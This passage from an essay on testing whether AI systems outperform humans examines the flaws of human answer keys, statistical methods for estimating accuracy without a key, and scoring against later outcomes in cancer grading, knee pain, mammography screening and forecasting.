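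Homan and colleagues define the truth about an item as the full distribution of people's ratings. If 30% of people find a tweet offensive, the right answer is 30%, so no item can mislead people under that definition. This removes the limit on the answer key, but a system can then be better than a person only at predicting what other people think, which is a sensible goal for judging offensiveness but not for detecting cancer.

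### Keeping only the items on which people agree

A test maker could also throw out the disputed items. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2009), in *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, worked out how clean the remaining items would be. They assume that every item is either easy, so all the labellers agree, or hard, so each labeller in effect tosses a coin. Some hard items remain because the labellers agree by chance.

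If two people label 1,000 yes/no items, guessing at random on the hard ones, and agree on 900, then the 100 disputed items are hard. Two random guesses match half the time, so about 100 of the agreed items are probably hard too. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman calculate, with 95% confidence, that hard items make up at most 13.8% of the agreed set. A third labeller lowers this upper bound to 7.7%, because three random guesses all match only a quarter of the time. With two labellers, the bound falls to 5% only if they disagree on at most 33 of the 1,000 items.

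If 125 of a test's 900 items are hard, two equally good systems could differ by up to 35 correct answers, or 3.9 percentage points, through luck alone. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman recommend that test makers publish an estimate of this noise with the data, so that nobody mistakes a smaller gap for progress.

The coin-toss model leaves out misleading items. Five coins all match one time in 16, but five labellers who each get a misleading item wrong nine times in ten will be unanimously wrong 59% of the time. In the five-labeller example, about 4% of the unanimous labels would be wrong. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman were writing about linguistics, where they doubt that a hard item always has a correct label, and note that medicine is different.

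Discarding disputed items also makes the test useless for showing that a system is better than its labellers. The labellers score 100% on the remaining items, and the hard cases where a better system could outperform them are gone.

### Settling the disputes

Most projects keep the disputed items and settle them by vote, discussion or asking an expert. In the retinal study, three specialists who discussed their disagreements found disease that their majority vote had missed. But they discussed only the photographs on which their first grades differed, so they never re-examined those they had all misjudged in the same way.

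In the example with misleading items, the five labellers disagree on about 27% of items. An expert who settled all of those correctly would cut the key's error rate from 5.1% to 3.0%. The remaining errors would be items on which all five gave the same wrong answer.

More labellers do help here, because the expert reviews an item if even one of them dissents. With 20 labellers, the remaining error rate falls to 0.6%, though the expert reviews about 71% of the items. An extra labeller is therefore more useful as a possible dissenter than as a voter, if the expert can identify the correct label. If the expert is no more accurate than the labellers and makes the same kinds of mistake, the final error rate is 6.2%, which is higher than with a simple vote.

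### Re-examining only the items a system got "wrong"

Test makers sometimes recheck the items on which a new system disagreed with the key, and correct the key where the recheck supports the system. Medical laboratories call this *discrepant analysis*. *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates* (Green, Black and Johnson, 1998) explains that laboratories adopted it because, when a new test is more sensitive than the reference, many infected people will be positive on the new test and negative on the reference. Laboratories retest samples with this pair of results and reclassify a person as infected if the retest confirms the new result.

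This favours the new test, though it sounds fair. Suppose a radiologist writes the answer key for 1,000 X-rays, and she and a system each get 10% of them wrong, independently of each other. A third reader, also wrong 10% of the time, rereads every X-ray on which they differ.

| | X-rays | Third reader sides with the system |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | not reread |
| Only the system wrong | 90 | 9 |
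| Only the key wrong | 90 | 81 |
| Both wrong | 10 | not reread |

The system agreed with the original key on 820 X-rays. After the third reader's corrections it agreed on 910, which raised its score from 82% to 91%. The score could not fall, because nobody reread the X-rays on which the system had been marked right. Replacing the third reader with a coin toss would also have added about 90 marks.

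The corrected key is the majority vote of the radiologist, the third reader and the system. When the radiologist and the system agree, they outvote the third reader, and when they differ, the third reader decides. The system therefore helps set the key used to grade it. Another radiologist who is also right 90% of the time, but who has no vote, would score about 88% against the same key, so the system appears to be three points better than an equally accurate human.

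*Verification of the ProPneumo-1 assay* evaluates a test for two bacteria that cause pneumonia. For one of them, the test agreed with the reference on 10 of 11 positive samples and 45 of 47 negative ones. After the laboratory retested the disputed samples with another method, both figures rose to 100%. The total also fell from 58 samples to 57, which reclassifying the three disputed samples can't explain.

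*Discrepant Analysis* (McAdam, 2000) used a hypothetical example to show how much the practice can inflate a test's results. *Discrepant Analysis Is an Inappropriate and Unscientific Method* (Hadgu, 2000) agreed and noted that several leading journals had already published attacks on it. The FDA discussed the question with its advisory panels in 1998, and its 2007 guidance on diagnostic tests gives the practice special attention.

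Its defenders claim that its estimates of specificity are typically less biased than estimates that take the culture as the truth. Hadgu disputes this in another article, but the defenders have a reasonable point. In the X-ray example, the corrected score of 91% is much closer to the system's true accuracy of 90% than the original 82% was. The correction does harm when someone compares that 91% with a human baseline that was not corrected in the same way.

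*Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, a 2026 study of a test for respiratory infections, handles the problem well. The researchers used a third test to recheck the samples behind 86 disagreements, and it agreed with the new test in 55. They reported these figures but reclassified nothing, because the third test has its own weaknesses and they had run it only on disputed samples. If testers also rechecked a random sample of the items on which the system and the answer key agree, they could estimate how many errors the two share.

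Rereading only the disputed items is still a fair way to compare the system with the person who wrote the key, since the agreed items count equally for both. In the example, each agrees with the corrected key on 910 X-rays, so they correctly score the same. The comparison is fair only if the third reader's errors are unrelated to those of the system and the person.

### Working out accuracy without a key

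Statisticians have also tried to do without a key. Suppose that three judges label the same yes/no items and nobody knows the right answers. Assume that their errors are independent and that each judge is equally accurate on the "yes" items and the "no" items. Two judges with accuracies a and b agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Let c be twice the agreement, minus 1. The formula then simplifies to

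c = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

Three judges form three pairs, which gives three equations for three unknown accuracies. Multiplying the two equations that contain the first judge and dividing by the third leaves only the first judge's accuracy:

(2a₁ − 1)² = c₁₂ × c₁₃ / c₂₃

Suppose two radiologists agree with each other on 82% of X-rays, and a system agrees with each of them on 86%. The values of c are 0.64, 0.72 and 0.72. For the system, 0.72 × 0.72 / 0.64 is 0.81, whose square root is 0.9, so its accuracy is 95%. For each radiologist, 0.64 × 0.72 / 0.72 is 0.64, whose square root is 0.8, so their accuracy is 90%. The tester can tell that the system is more accurate than both radiologists without knowing the right answer for any X-ray.

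Two judges would not be enough, because their agreement rate alone can't determine both of their accuracies. *Measuring the reliability of clinical data* recommends using three observers for this reason, and illustrates the method with three radiologists who independently assessed the same patients.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a more general method for patient records, where doctors may record different answers for the same patient. It handles questions with more than two answers and estimates how often each observer gives each wrong answer. The method starts with a provisional key, such as the majority vote, and uses it to estimate each observer's error rates. It then makes a new key that gives more weight to the observers who look more reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing,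 a process Dawid and Skene call "slow but sure". The manual for Stan, a statistical programming language, presents the same model and notes that it is easy to extend to data in which some raters skip some items.

Weighting labellers by their accuracy can do much better than majority voting. If one labeller is right 95% of the time and two others 70% of the time, all independently, their majority vote is right only 89% of the time, which is worse than the good labeller alone. Agreement rates show which labeller is the good one, because that labeller agrees with each of the others on 68% of items, while the other two agree with each other on only 58%. Dawid and Skene's method would learn to follow the good labeller.

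Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, found that two judges, in this case diagnostic tests, are enough if both are used on two groups with different rates of the disease. Each group gives three independent figures: how often both tests are positive, how often only the first is, and how often only the second is. That makes six figures for six unknowns: two error rates for each test and the share of people with the disease in each group.

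They tried this on two skin tests for tuberculosis, the standard Mantoux test and the newer Tine test, using results from 555 people in a school district in the southern US and 1,322 people at the Missouri State Sanatorium. The method estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had tuberculosis, and that Mantoux missed 3.4% of cases and Tine 3.1%. The sanatorium study also included 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been proven by growing the bacteria. Mantoux missed 3.0% of them and Tine 3.3%.

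Hui and Walter consider it reasonable to assume independent errors for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. Their own two tests both look for a skin reaction on the arm, so the comparison with proven cases was an important check.

A tester could apply the method to a system and a radiologist, using cases from a screening clinic and a cancer hospital. But the method requires each judge's error rates to be the same in both places, and early tumours at the clinic are probably harder to see than advanced ones at the hospital.

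The equations also have a second solution, in which the healthy and sick people are swapped and every judge's answers are reversed. Ruling it out requires assuming that at least one judge does better than guessing.

### When the judges share errors

Now take the two radiologists who each misjudge 10 of 100 X-rays, 8 of them the same, and the system that never makes a mistake. The radiologists agree with each other on 96% of X-rays, and the system agrees with each of them on 90%. The formula gives these results:

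| | Radiologists' accuracy | System's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| According to the formula | 98% | 92% |
| In fact | 90% | 100% |

The formula's mistake is worse than an ordinary answer key's because the formula appears impartial. The mistake also can't be detected from the counts of agreement and disagreement. If the radiologists really were 98% accurate and the system 92%, with independent errors, all three would agree on 88 X-rays, the system would be the odd one out on 8, and each radiologist on 2. The shared errors produce the same counts.

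Torrance (1994), in a master's thesis, found that when some observers make the same errors, such estimates of error rates are usually too low for those observers and too high for any independent ones. Torrance considers the method most dangerous when the disease is rare and false positives are common, which is often the case in screening. A system that learned differently from people is like the independent observer, so it will look worse than it is.

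Dawid and Skene's weighting has the same weakness. It gives the most weight to labellers who agree most with the others, so if two novices share a misconception, it can adopt their answer and discount an expert's correct one.

With three judges, the model has seven unknowns (two error rates per judge and the frequency of the disease) and seven independent figures to fit, which come from the eight possible combinations of answers. With four judges, it has nine unknowns and 15 figures, so a bad fit can reveal that the errors are not independent.

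That warning would not tell the tester who is right. In the voting example, about 90% of labellers give the wrong answer on a misleading item and about 94% give the right answer on an ordinary one, so the votes look almost identical. Adding more radiologists would make it clearer that the system disagrees with them on certain X-rays, but somebody would still have to find out what those X-rays showed. A different kind of evidence, such as a blood test, is more useful than another radiologist because it is less likely to be wrong about the same patients.

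### Setting limits instead of estimating accuracy

Xu and colleagues need only an upper limit on the average annotator's true accuracy that is below a lower limit on the system's, not an estimate of either accuracy.

The upper limit comes from the fact that two annotators always agree when both are right. If one being right makes it no less likely that the other is right, then the chance that both are right is at least the product of their accuracies. For two people who are each right with probability a, this means

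a² ≤ agreement, so a ≤ √agreement

With more annotators, Xu and colleagues take the square root of the average agreement over all pairs. The two radiologists with independent errors, who agree on 82% of X-rays, can be at most 90.6% accurate, which is close to their true accuracy of 90%. The pair who share errors and agree on 96% can be at most 98% accurate. The three-judge formula also gave 98% for this pair, which was wrong as an estimate of their accuracy but is correct as an upper limit. When annotators share errors, Xu and colleagues' method is less likely to certify a better system, but it doesn't lead to a false claim.

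A system's agreement score is a lower limit on its true accuracy if, when the key is wrong, the system gives the true answer at least as often as it repeats the key's answer. The agreement score includes the items that the system and the key both get right, plus those on which they give the same wrong answer. True accuracy also includes the items that both get right, but adds those that the system gets right and the key gets wrong. Under the assumption, there are at least as many of these as there are shared errors.

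Xu and colleagues applied the two limits to published results on the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) and two versions of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of sentences from film reviews. SST-2 has two labels, positive and negative, and SST-5 has five, from very negative to very positive.

| Test | Items | Upper limit for people, as proved | Tighter upper limit | Best system's score | Confidence that the system is better |
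|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 10,000 | 90.4% | 87.9% | 91.9% | 0.9999 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 96.0% | 93.9% | 97.1% | 0.62 |
| SST-5 | 2,210 | 79.0% | 66.0% | 59.1% | not certified |

The proof counts each annotator's perfect agreement with themselves, which raises the limit when there are only a few annotators. The tighter version leaves those self-comparisons out, and Xu and colleagues used it to calculate their confidence figures. With the 90.4% limit, the same calculation gives a confidence of only about 0.7 for SNLI.

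The tighter limit holds if the annotators are equally accurate, but it can fail if they aren't. If one annotator is always right and another is right half the time, they agree on 50% of items. The square root of 50% is 71%, but their average accuracy is 75%. The labels in SNLI come from a large pool of workers, so the five labels on each item are probably about equally reliable and the 87.9% is defensible. Much of the 0.9999 still depends on the assumption of equal reliability.

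The failure on SST-5 doesn't show that people are better than the system. Pairs of annotators agreed on only about 44% of those sentences, and the system matched the key on 59%. The annotators' true accuracy could be far below 66%, but the method can't establish that. SST-5 also has only three annotators per sentence, although Xu and colleagues recommend more annotators than categories.

More labellers did help in their experiment with coloured shapes, where ten people labelled every image. As more votes went into the key, it improved, and the systems' agreement with it rose towards their true accuracy. The stronger system exceeded both versions of the upper limit once the key combined answers from more than four people for colours and more than six for shapes. The weaker system's lead over people on colours was small, and even with more than seven labellers the two limits were too close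 for a firm conclusion.

### A copy of the key would be certified

The second assumption is the weak point because it may not hold for a system that has learned to imitate the annotators. Xu and colleagues call the assumption mild because even random guessing satisfies it, since a random guess is as likely to be the true answer as any particular wrong one.

A system that copies the radiologist's answers to the 100 X-rays, including her 10 errors, agrees with the key on every item, so the method estimates its true accuracy at 100%. The upper limit for her and her colleague is 98%, or 99% if self-comparisons are included. On a large enough test, the method would certify with near certainty that the copy is better than the average radiologist, although the copy and both radiologists are right 90% of the time. The copy is wrong whenever the key is wrong, which is the opposite of what the method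 assumes. The perfect system scores 90%, so the method would not certify it.

A system that copies a majority vote is a more awkward case. If the majority vote of five labellers is right 95% of the time and each labeller is right 90% of the time, the system really is better than the average labeller. The method would reach this true conclusion for a false reason, since it would also put the system's accuracy at 100%. The result would be unimpressive, because the system is exactly as good as asking five people. A system can beat the average labeller just by smoothing out individual errors, as Goldberg's models of psychologists did.

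Few systems copy a key outright, but on yes/no items the second assumption fails when the system repeats more than half of the key's errors. The 2023 version of the paper, published at ICLR, a machine learning conference, has the same limits and results as the 2021 preprint by Xu and colleagues. It adds that the assumptions may fail if a group of annotators colludes. A system and the teachers it imitates can cause the same failure unintentionally.

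### How many true answers does the check need?

Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of true answers to test the assumptions. The size needed depends on how accurate the key is, because only the items that the key gets wrong provide evidence about the second assumption.

If 5% of the key is wrong, a tester with 200 true answers should find about 10 errors. If the system is right on 9 of those 10 yes/no items, the assumption almost certainly holds, because a system that repeated half of the key's errors would do that well only about 1% of the time. If the system is right on 7 of the 10, chance is a plausible explanation, because the same system would do that well about 17% of the time, and the tester needs more items. If only 1% of the key is wrong, finding 10 errors takes about 1,000 true answers.

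The tester has to choose these items at random, because the errors that break the assumption occur on items where the system and the key agree.

The best source of true answers for SNLI sentence pairs is probably a few careful linguists, who may well agree with the annotators on the misleading items.

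## Can later outcomes replace human judgement?

Whether a tumour grows doesn't depend on what the radiologist or the system reports, so a tester who is willing to wait can score both against what happened to the patient. No later event will show whether one sentence follows from another, so for that task a tester can't do much better than rely on the judgement of a few careful linguists.

In the earlier example of 1,000 scans, the perfect system's 20 "false alarms" were all diseased patients whom the panel had missed. If those 20 patients fall ill over the next two years and the tester counts them as diseased, the system's sensitivity is 100% and the panel's is 80%.

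### Prostate grades and later deaths

When a surgeon removes a cancerous prostate, a pathologist examines slides of it and assigns the cancer to one of five Grade Groups. The grade depends on how much of the tumour shows each of three growth patterns, numbered 3 to 5 from least to most aggressive. Doctors use the grade to decide on further treatment such as radiotherapy, but pathologists disagree about it in 30% to 50% of cases. Several teams had already built software that graded about as well as experts, using experts' grades as the correct answers.

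In *Predicting prostate cancer specific-mortality with artificial intelligence-based Gleason grading* (2021), Wulczyn, Nagpal and colleagues tested whether such software could predict who would die. They trained a network on 112 million image patches labelled by pathologists, then used it to calculate the percentage of each tumour that showed each Gleason pattern in slides from patients at a hospital in Graz, Austria. A statistical model combined these percentages into a risk score, using weights fitted to the patients' deaths. To avoid testing the model on its own training data, the researchers scored each patient with weights fitted to all the others.

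They measured success with the *C-index*, which is roughly the chance that, of two patients, the one who dies of the disease sooner has the higher risk score. Guessing gives 0.5. For 1,517 patients, the hospital's old pathology reports included a grade, and the researchers could compare the two:

| Source of the risk ranking | C-index |
|---|---|
| Grade Groups in the pathologists' reports | 0.79 |
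| Software, continuous score | 0.87 |
| Software, sorted into five groups of the same sizes as the pathologists' | 0.85 |

The pathologists had put 436 of these patients in the three highest groups. The software put 181 of the 436 in its two lowest groups, and none of the 181 died of prostate cancer during the study. Scoring the software against the pathologists' grades would have counted all 181 as errors.

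This software learned to recognise the patterns from pathologists and still ranked patients better than the pathologists' reports did. Like Goldberg's models of psychologists, it applied the experts' criteria consistently. It also measured the patterns more precisely, and its weights were fitted to patient deaths. Patterns 4 and 5 received nearly equal weight, although the pathologists' scale treats 5 as worse. The weights probably don't fully explain why the software ranked patients better, because the results were similar when the researchers converted the pattern percentages directly into Grade Groups.

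Although the study included 1,517 patients, only 53 died of prostate cancer, so the evidence for the software's lead is limited. The 95% confidence interval for the lead of 0.08 runs from 0.01 to 0.15. The software was compared with whichever pathologist had written each patient's report between 2000 and 2014, while grading rules were changing. Specialists in prostate cancer predict outcomes better than other pathologists, and Wulczyn and colleagues did not test the software against these specialists.

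Developers can also leave the pathologists' grades out of training. *Harnessing artificial intelligence for prostate cancer management* recommends training directly on slides and long-term follow-up, because slides contain information that the grading system ignores. *Artificial intelligence unravels interpretable malignancy grades of prostate cancer on histology images* uses data from 2,647 patients followed for at least ten years to develop a new scale with four risk groups, and reports that this scale predicts outcomes better than the five standard groups.

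### Asking the patient about the pain

Radiologists grade osteoarthritis of the knee from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which doctors developed in the 1950s with white British patients. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. Some researchers have concluded that the extra pain comes from outside the knee, for example from stress. Alternatively, the pain could come from something in the knee that the scale doesn't measure.

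Stanford HAI's *A Better Measuring Stick* (2021) describes how a team including the Stanford computer scientist Jure Leskovec trained a neural network to predict patients' own pain scores from their X-rays. The data came from 4,172 people who had osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. The team trained the network on 2,877 of them and tested it on the other 1,295. On a 100-point scale, Black patients' pain was on average 10.6 points worse than other patients'. The team then compared patients whose knees looked equally bad, first by the radiologists' grade and then by the network's prediction.

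| Comparing patients with the same | Remaining gap in pain | Share of the gap explained |
|---|---|---|
| (no adjustment) | 10.6 points | |
| Radiologists' grade | 9.7 points | 9% |
| Network's prediction | 6.1 points | 43% |

A network trained to match the radiologists would have learned to give these patients the same low grades. The radiologists still had some influence on the actual network, because the team also trained it to predict their grades, a secondary task meant to steer it towards medically meaningful features.

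The diversity of the training data also mattered. When the team removed all Black patients from the training set, the network explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the radiologists' grade did. Networks trained on equally large but diverse sets explained 4.9 times as much on average.

Leskovec told Stanford HAI that the pain "is, in fact, in the knee", a stronger claim than the results support. The network found signs in the X-rays that correlate with pain, and the team checked that it was not just inferring the patient's race, income or weight. But more than half of the racial gap remained unexplained, and the network explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the radiologists' grade. Nobody knows which features of the knee the network uses, and Grote and Keeling (2022) point out in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* that the team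 offers no causal explanation.

Another study suggests that radiologists may see more than their single grade conveys. In *Comparing image analysis approaches versus expert readers*, Minciullo, Parkes and colleagues (2018) trained a program to identify people with knee pain from 36 features that readers had graded on each X-ray, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint. Software that measured the shape and texture of the bones did no better than the program using the readers' grades. The two studies used different software and different patients, so they don't contradict each other. But the fairest human comparison for a network trained on pain may be a radiologist's full description, with the features weighted to predict pain.

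Minciullo and colleagues also found that the outcome was noisy. With the readers' features, the AUC (the measure from the retinal studies) was between 0.63 and 0.67 when they used a single report of pain. It rose to 0.74 when they kept only people who gave the same answer on three occasions. Some of that rise probably comes from losing borderline patients, since only 1,066 of the 2,756 participants remained.

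An outcome can also provide a target where human judgement offers almost none. In *A deep learning method for predicting knee osteoarthritis radiographic progression from MRI* (Schiratti, Dubois and colleagues, 2021), two radiologists looked at 150 pairs of knees and tried to say which knee in each pair would lose cartilage within a year. They were right about 58% and 60% of the time and said that most of their choices were virtually random. The researchers' model scored 65% on the same scale. Its lead is uncertain because the margin of error on 150 pairs is about eight points either way and the model was scored on a different set of knees.

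### Cancers on scans that readers called normal

Breast screening programmes record *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening. In many countries two people read every mammogram, yet screening in Germany found only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* lists reasons for the misses, including dense breast tissue, tumours with only slight signs, and radiologist error. Some cancers will have started growing after the scan, so no reader could have found them.

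Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammography system on the scans of 115,973 women whom five British screening services had examined in 2015 and 2016. They followed the women's records for 39 months, long enough to include the next routine screening three years later.

| When doctors found the cancer | Cancers | Share the system flagged on the original scan |
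|---|---|---|
| At the original screening | 876 | 91.3% |
| Between screenings | 336 | 25.0% |
| At the next screening | 789 | 25.1% |
| Total | 2,001 | 54.1% |

The first of the two human readers flagged 43.7% of the 2,001 cancers. The system found about 210 more cancers than that reader, but also flagged roughly 1,200 more women.

If the researchers had counted only the cancers found at the original screening, the system's sensitivity would have been 91.3%, and its flags on about 280 women whose cancers doctors found later would have counted as false alarms. These women's scans are the real counterparts of the 20 disputed scans in the earlier example.

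Some of those 280 flags may have been correct by chance. The system flagged 6.5% of all women, so chance alone would have led it to flag about that share of the later cancers, but it flagged 25%. For the interval cancers it flagged, it marked the correct breast 88% of the time and the exact spot 58%.

The two keys can also give different results on whether a system has improved. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares an older and a newer version of a commercial system that scores mammograms from 1 to 10. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that readers had found at screening, up from 87.1%, but to only 44.5% of interval cancers, compared with 45.0% for the older version. A developer who tested only on cancers found at screening would have seen clear progress, but the system had become no better at finding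 the ones that people missed.

### A randomised trial of AI-supported screening

These studies used old scans, and nobody had acted on the software's answers. The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned women either to have each mammogram read by two radiologists, or to have software send it to one or two radiologists and highlight suspicious areas for them. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports 53,043 women in the group with AI support and 52,872 in the group without.

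Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The figures for cancers found at screening come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, which also reports that AI support cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

| | With AI support | Two radiologists |
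|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial mainly tested whether AI support would increase interval cancers, and it met the target of a rate no more than 20% higher. The rate was 12% lower with AI support, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years, which treats an uncertain difference as a finding. The AI group had about 82 interval cancers and the control group about 93. At these rates, each group would need about 300,000 women for the expected difference to reach two standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical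 significance.

The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it is harder to interpret. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. If none of the extra cancers found in the AI group would ever have caused symptoms, and interval cancers had therefore stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78% (6.4 / (6.4 + 1.76)). So most of the increase could have come from overdiagnosis.

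Other results make that less likely. Sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for cancers still confined to where they began, and the AI group had fewer large interval cancers (38 compared with 48). The European Cancer Prevention Organization's panel is also reassured that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. This is weak evidence, because a harmless cancer would often look like that too. Longer follow-up would help, because cancers that doctors find early should be missing from later screenings, whereas harmless ones would add to the total.

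MASAI compared radiologists assisted by software with pairs of radiologists working without it. The results support using the software in this way, but they don't show that it reads mammograms better than a radiologist.

### How many events does a forecaster need?

Forecasts can be checked against outcomes without biopsies or death certificates. A person or a system gives the probability of an event, such as a government losing a vote, and later everyone learns whether it happened. The usual measure is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

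Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7. One forecaster says 0.7 and another says 0.6.

| | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Forecast of 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.22 |

The better forecaster gets the worse score 30% of the time. For an event with probability p and a forecast f, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

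The first term is the uncertainty of the event, which affects every forecaster equally. The second is the penalty for a wrong probability. It is zero only when f equals p, so on average nobody can beat a forecaster who gives the true probability.

The main advantage of scoring against later outcomes instead of a human answer key is that the errors average out over many events. Both methods sometimes mark the better answer down, but outcomes do so by chance. Errors that people share with a human key remain however long the test is.

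It can take a lot of events, though. In the example, the better forecaster gains 0.07 when the event happens and loses 0.13 when it doesn't. The average gain is 0.01 and the standard deviation is 0.20 × √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.092. The number of independent events needed before the expected gap equals two standard errors is

16p(1 − p) / (f − p)²

which is 336 here. Even then, the better forecaster has only about an even chance of showing a lead that large. For an 80% chance, the test needs about 660 events. If the weaker forecaster says 0.65 instead of 0.6, the figure of 336 rises to 1,344, because halving the gap between forecasts quadruples the number of events.

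This makes it difficult to establish that a system has passed "superforecaster level", because the combined forecasts of a good group of experts should be close to the true probabilities. Detecting a slight improvement on them may take thousands of questions. The questions must also be independent, because fifty that all depend on one election provide much less evidence than fifty unrelated ones. The events must come after the forecasts, since a language model tested on last year's news may have read the results during training.

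Persuasion can produce outcomes much faster. A charity could randomly assign people to talk to either a system or a professional fundraiser and count the money each group gives. No judge has to decide which argued better, and the system's total can exceed the fundraiser's by any amount. The totals would show which was more persuasive, but not whether the system had told the donors the truth.

### When a decision hides the outcome

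Many outcomes can be observed only if someone makes a particular decision. For example, a court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the bail judge releases them instead of keeping them in jail. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem, because human decisions determine which cases have a known outcome, or label.

Suppose a judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants, and 70 of them fail to return. An algorithm would release 600 of the same defendants, plus 100 whom the judge jailed. Of the 600, 45 failed to return. Nobody knows how many of the other 100 would have, because they were in jail. If all of them would have returned, the algorithm's failure rate is 45 out of 700, or 6.4%. If none would have, it is 145 out of 700, or 20.7%. The judge's rate is 10%, so the records can't show which is better.

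A tester could assume that the 100 jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. But the judge may have jailed them because of something that isn't in the records, such as a threat made in court, and then the algorithm would look better than it is.

Differences between judges can partly solve this problem. Suppose a court assigns cases to judges at random. A lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants, of whom 99 fail to return, and a stricter judge releases 800 of 1,000, of whom 72 fail to return. The algorithm then chooses 100 of the lenient judge's 900 to keep in jail. If those 100 include 40 of the 99 who failed to return, the algorithm would have released 800 people with 59 failures, compared with the stricter judge's 72. The court already knows what all 900 did, so the comparison requires no guesses about jailed defendants. However, the method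 works only for algorithms that are stricter than the lenient judge, and it can't show what the 100 people the lenient judge jailed would have done.

The British mammography study has a similar problem. Of its 2,001 cancers, 876 are in the ground truth because human readers recalled the women for tests. The system got credit for flagging a cancer that the readers missed only if the cancer came to light within 39 months. A slow-growing cancer counts in the readers' favour if they found it, but may count as a false alarm if only the system did, so the ground truth is still biased towards the readers.

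### When treatment changes the outcome

A correct warning can also prevent the event that would have confirmed it. Suppose a pathologist identifies 100 men as high-risk, and software identifies a different 100. In each group, 20 men would die without further treatment. Doctors have seen only the pathologist's grades, so they treat only the first group, which cuts its deaths to 10. In the records, 10% of the pathologist's high-risk patients died, compared with 20% of the software's. The software appears twice as good at spotting dangerous cancers, although the two were equally good.

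Wulczyn and colleagues checked for this effect by analysing separately the 1,327 men with no known treatment after surgery. In this group, the software's C-index was 0.85 and the pathologists' was 0.77, the same lead as before. Treatment therefore probably doesn't explain the software's advantage, although the researchers knew only about treatment at the hospital that did the surgery.

### Slow answers and substitute outcomes

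By the time outcomes are known, the test results may no longer apply to current conditions. Kelly and colleagues reported in 2026 on scans from 2015 and 2016. In 2023, they ran the system in two London screening services without affecting anyone's care. Using the threshold chosen from the older scans, it flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers had to reset the threshold after about two weeks. The system still ranked scans about as well as before, but its published sensitivity and specificity depended on a threshold that no longer suited the clinics.

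Researchers can shorten the wait by measuring something that usually comes before the outcome they care about. In trials of osteoarthritis drugs, regulators recommend measuring how much the gap between the bones of the knee narrows. Schiratti and colleagues trained their model to predict this narrowing a year ahead, but they cite an eight-year analysis of the same group of patients that found no association between narrowing and worsening pain. A model could therefore predict the narrowing perfectly and still be of little use to patients who want to know whether their pain will get worse.

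Official records can also be misleading. The prostate study attributed a death to prostate cancer if the death certificate had either of two codes, one of which covers cancers of other urinary organs. With only 53 deaths, a few wrong codes could noticeably change the comparison.

A more serious mistake is to choose an outcome that human decisions have already distorted. Grote and Keeling cite a study of software that allocated health care resources. The study found that using health costs to measure need could put Black patients at a disadvantage. Suppose two equally ill patients cost the health system $4,000 and $8,000 a year because the first has trouble getting appointments. Software that predicts costs perfectly will rank the second patient as twice as needy, and the first will be less likely to get extra help.

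## Can an answer be checked by someone who could not have found it?

Some answers need no waiting for an outcome, because people who could never have found them can test them straight away.

In one puzzle, the solver must find four whole numbers, none above 7, such that no two selections from them add up to the same total. This takes some trial and error, since the obvious choice of 1, 2, 4 and 8 breaks the limit. But anyone who can add can check the answer 3, 5, 6 and 7 by listing the 16 possible selections, including the empty one. Their totals are 0, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 15, 16, 18 and 21, which are all different.

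This check compares the answer with the rules of the puzzle rather than with someone else's answer. Human mistakes in an answer key therefore can't lower a good system's score, and a system that solves puzzles no person could solve gets full credit.

### Checking a multiplication with coin tosses

Sometimes we can calculate how much easier it is to check an answer than to find it. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying two n-by-n matrices by the school method takes n³ multiplications, or a trillion when n = 10,000. Faster methods exist, but nobody has found one that needs only about n² steps.

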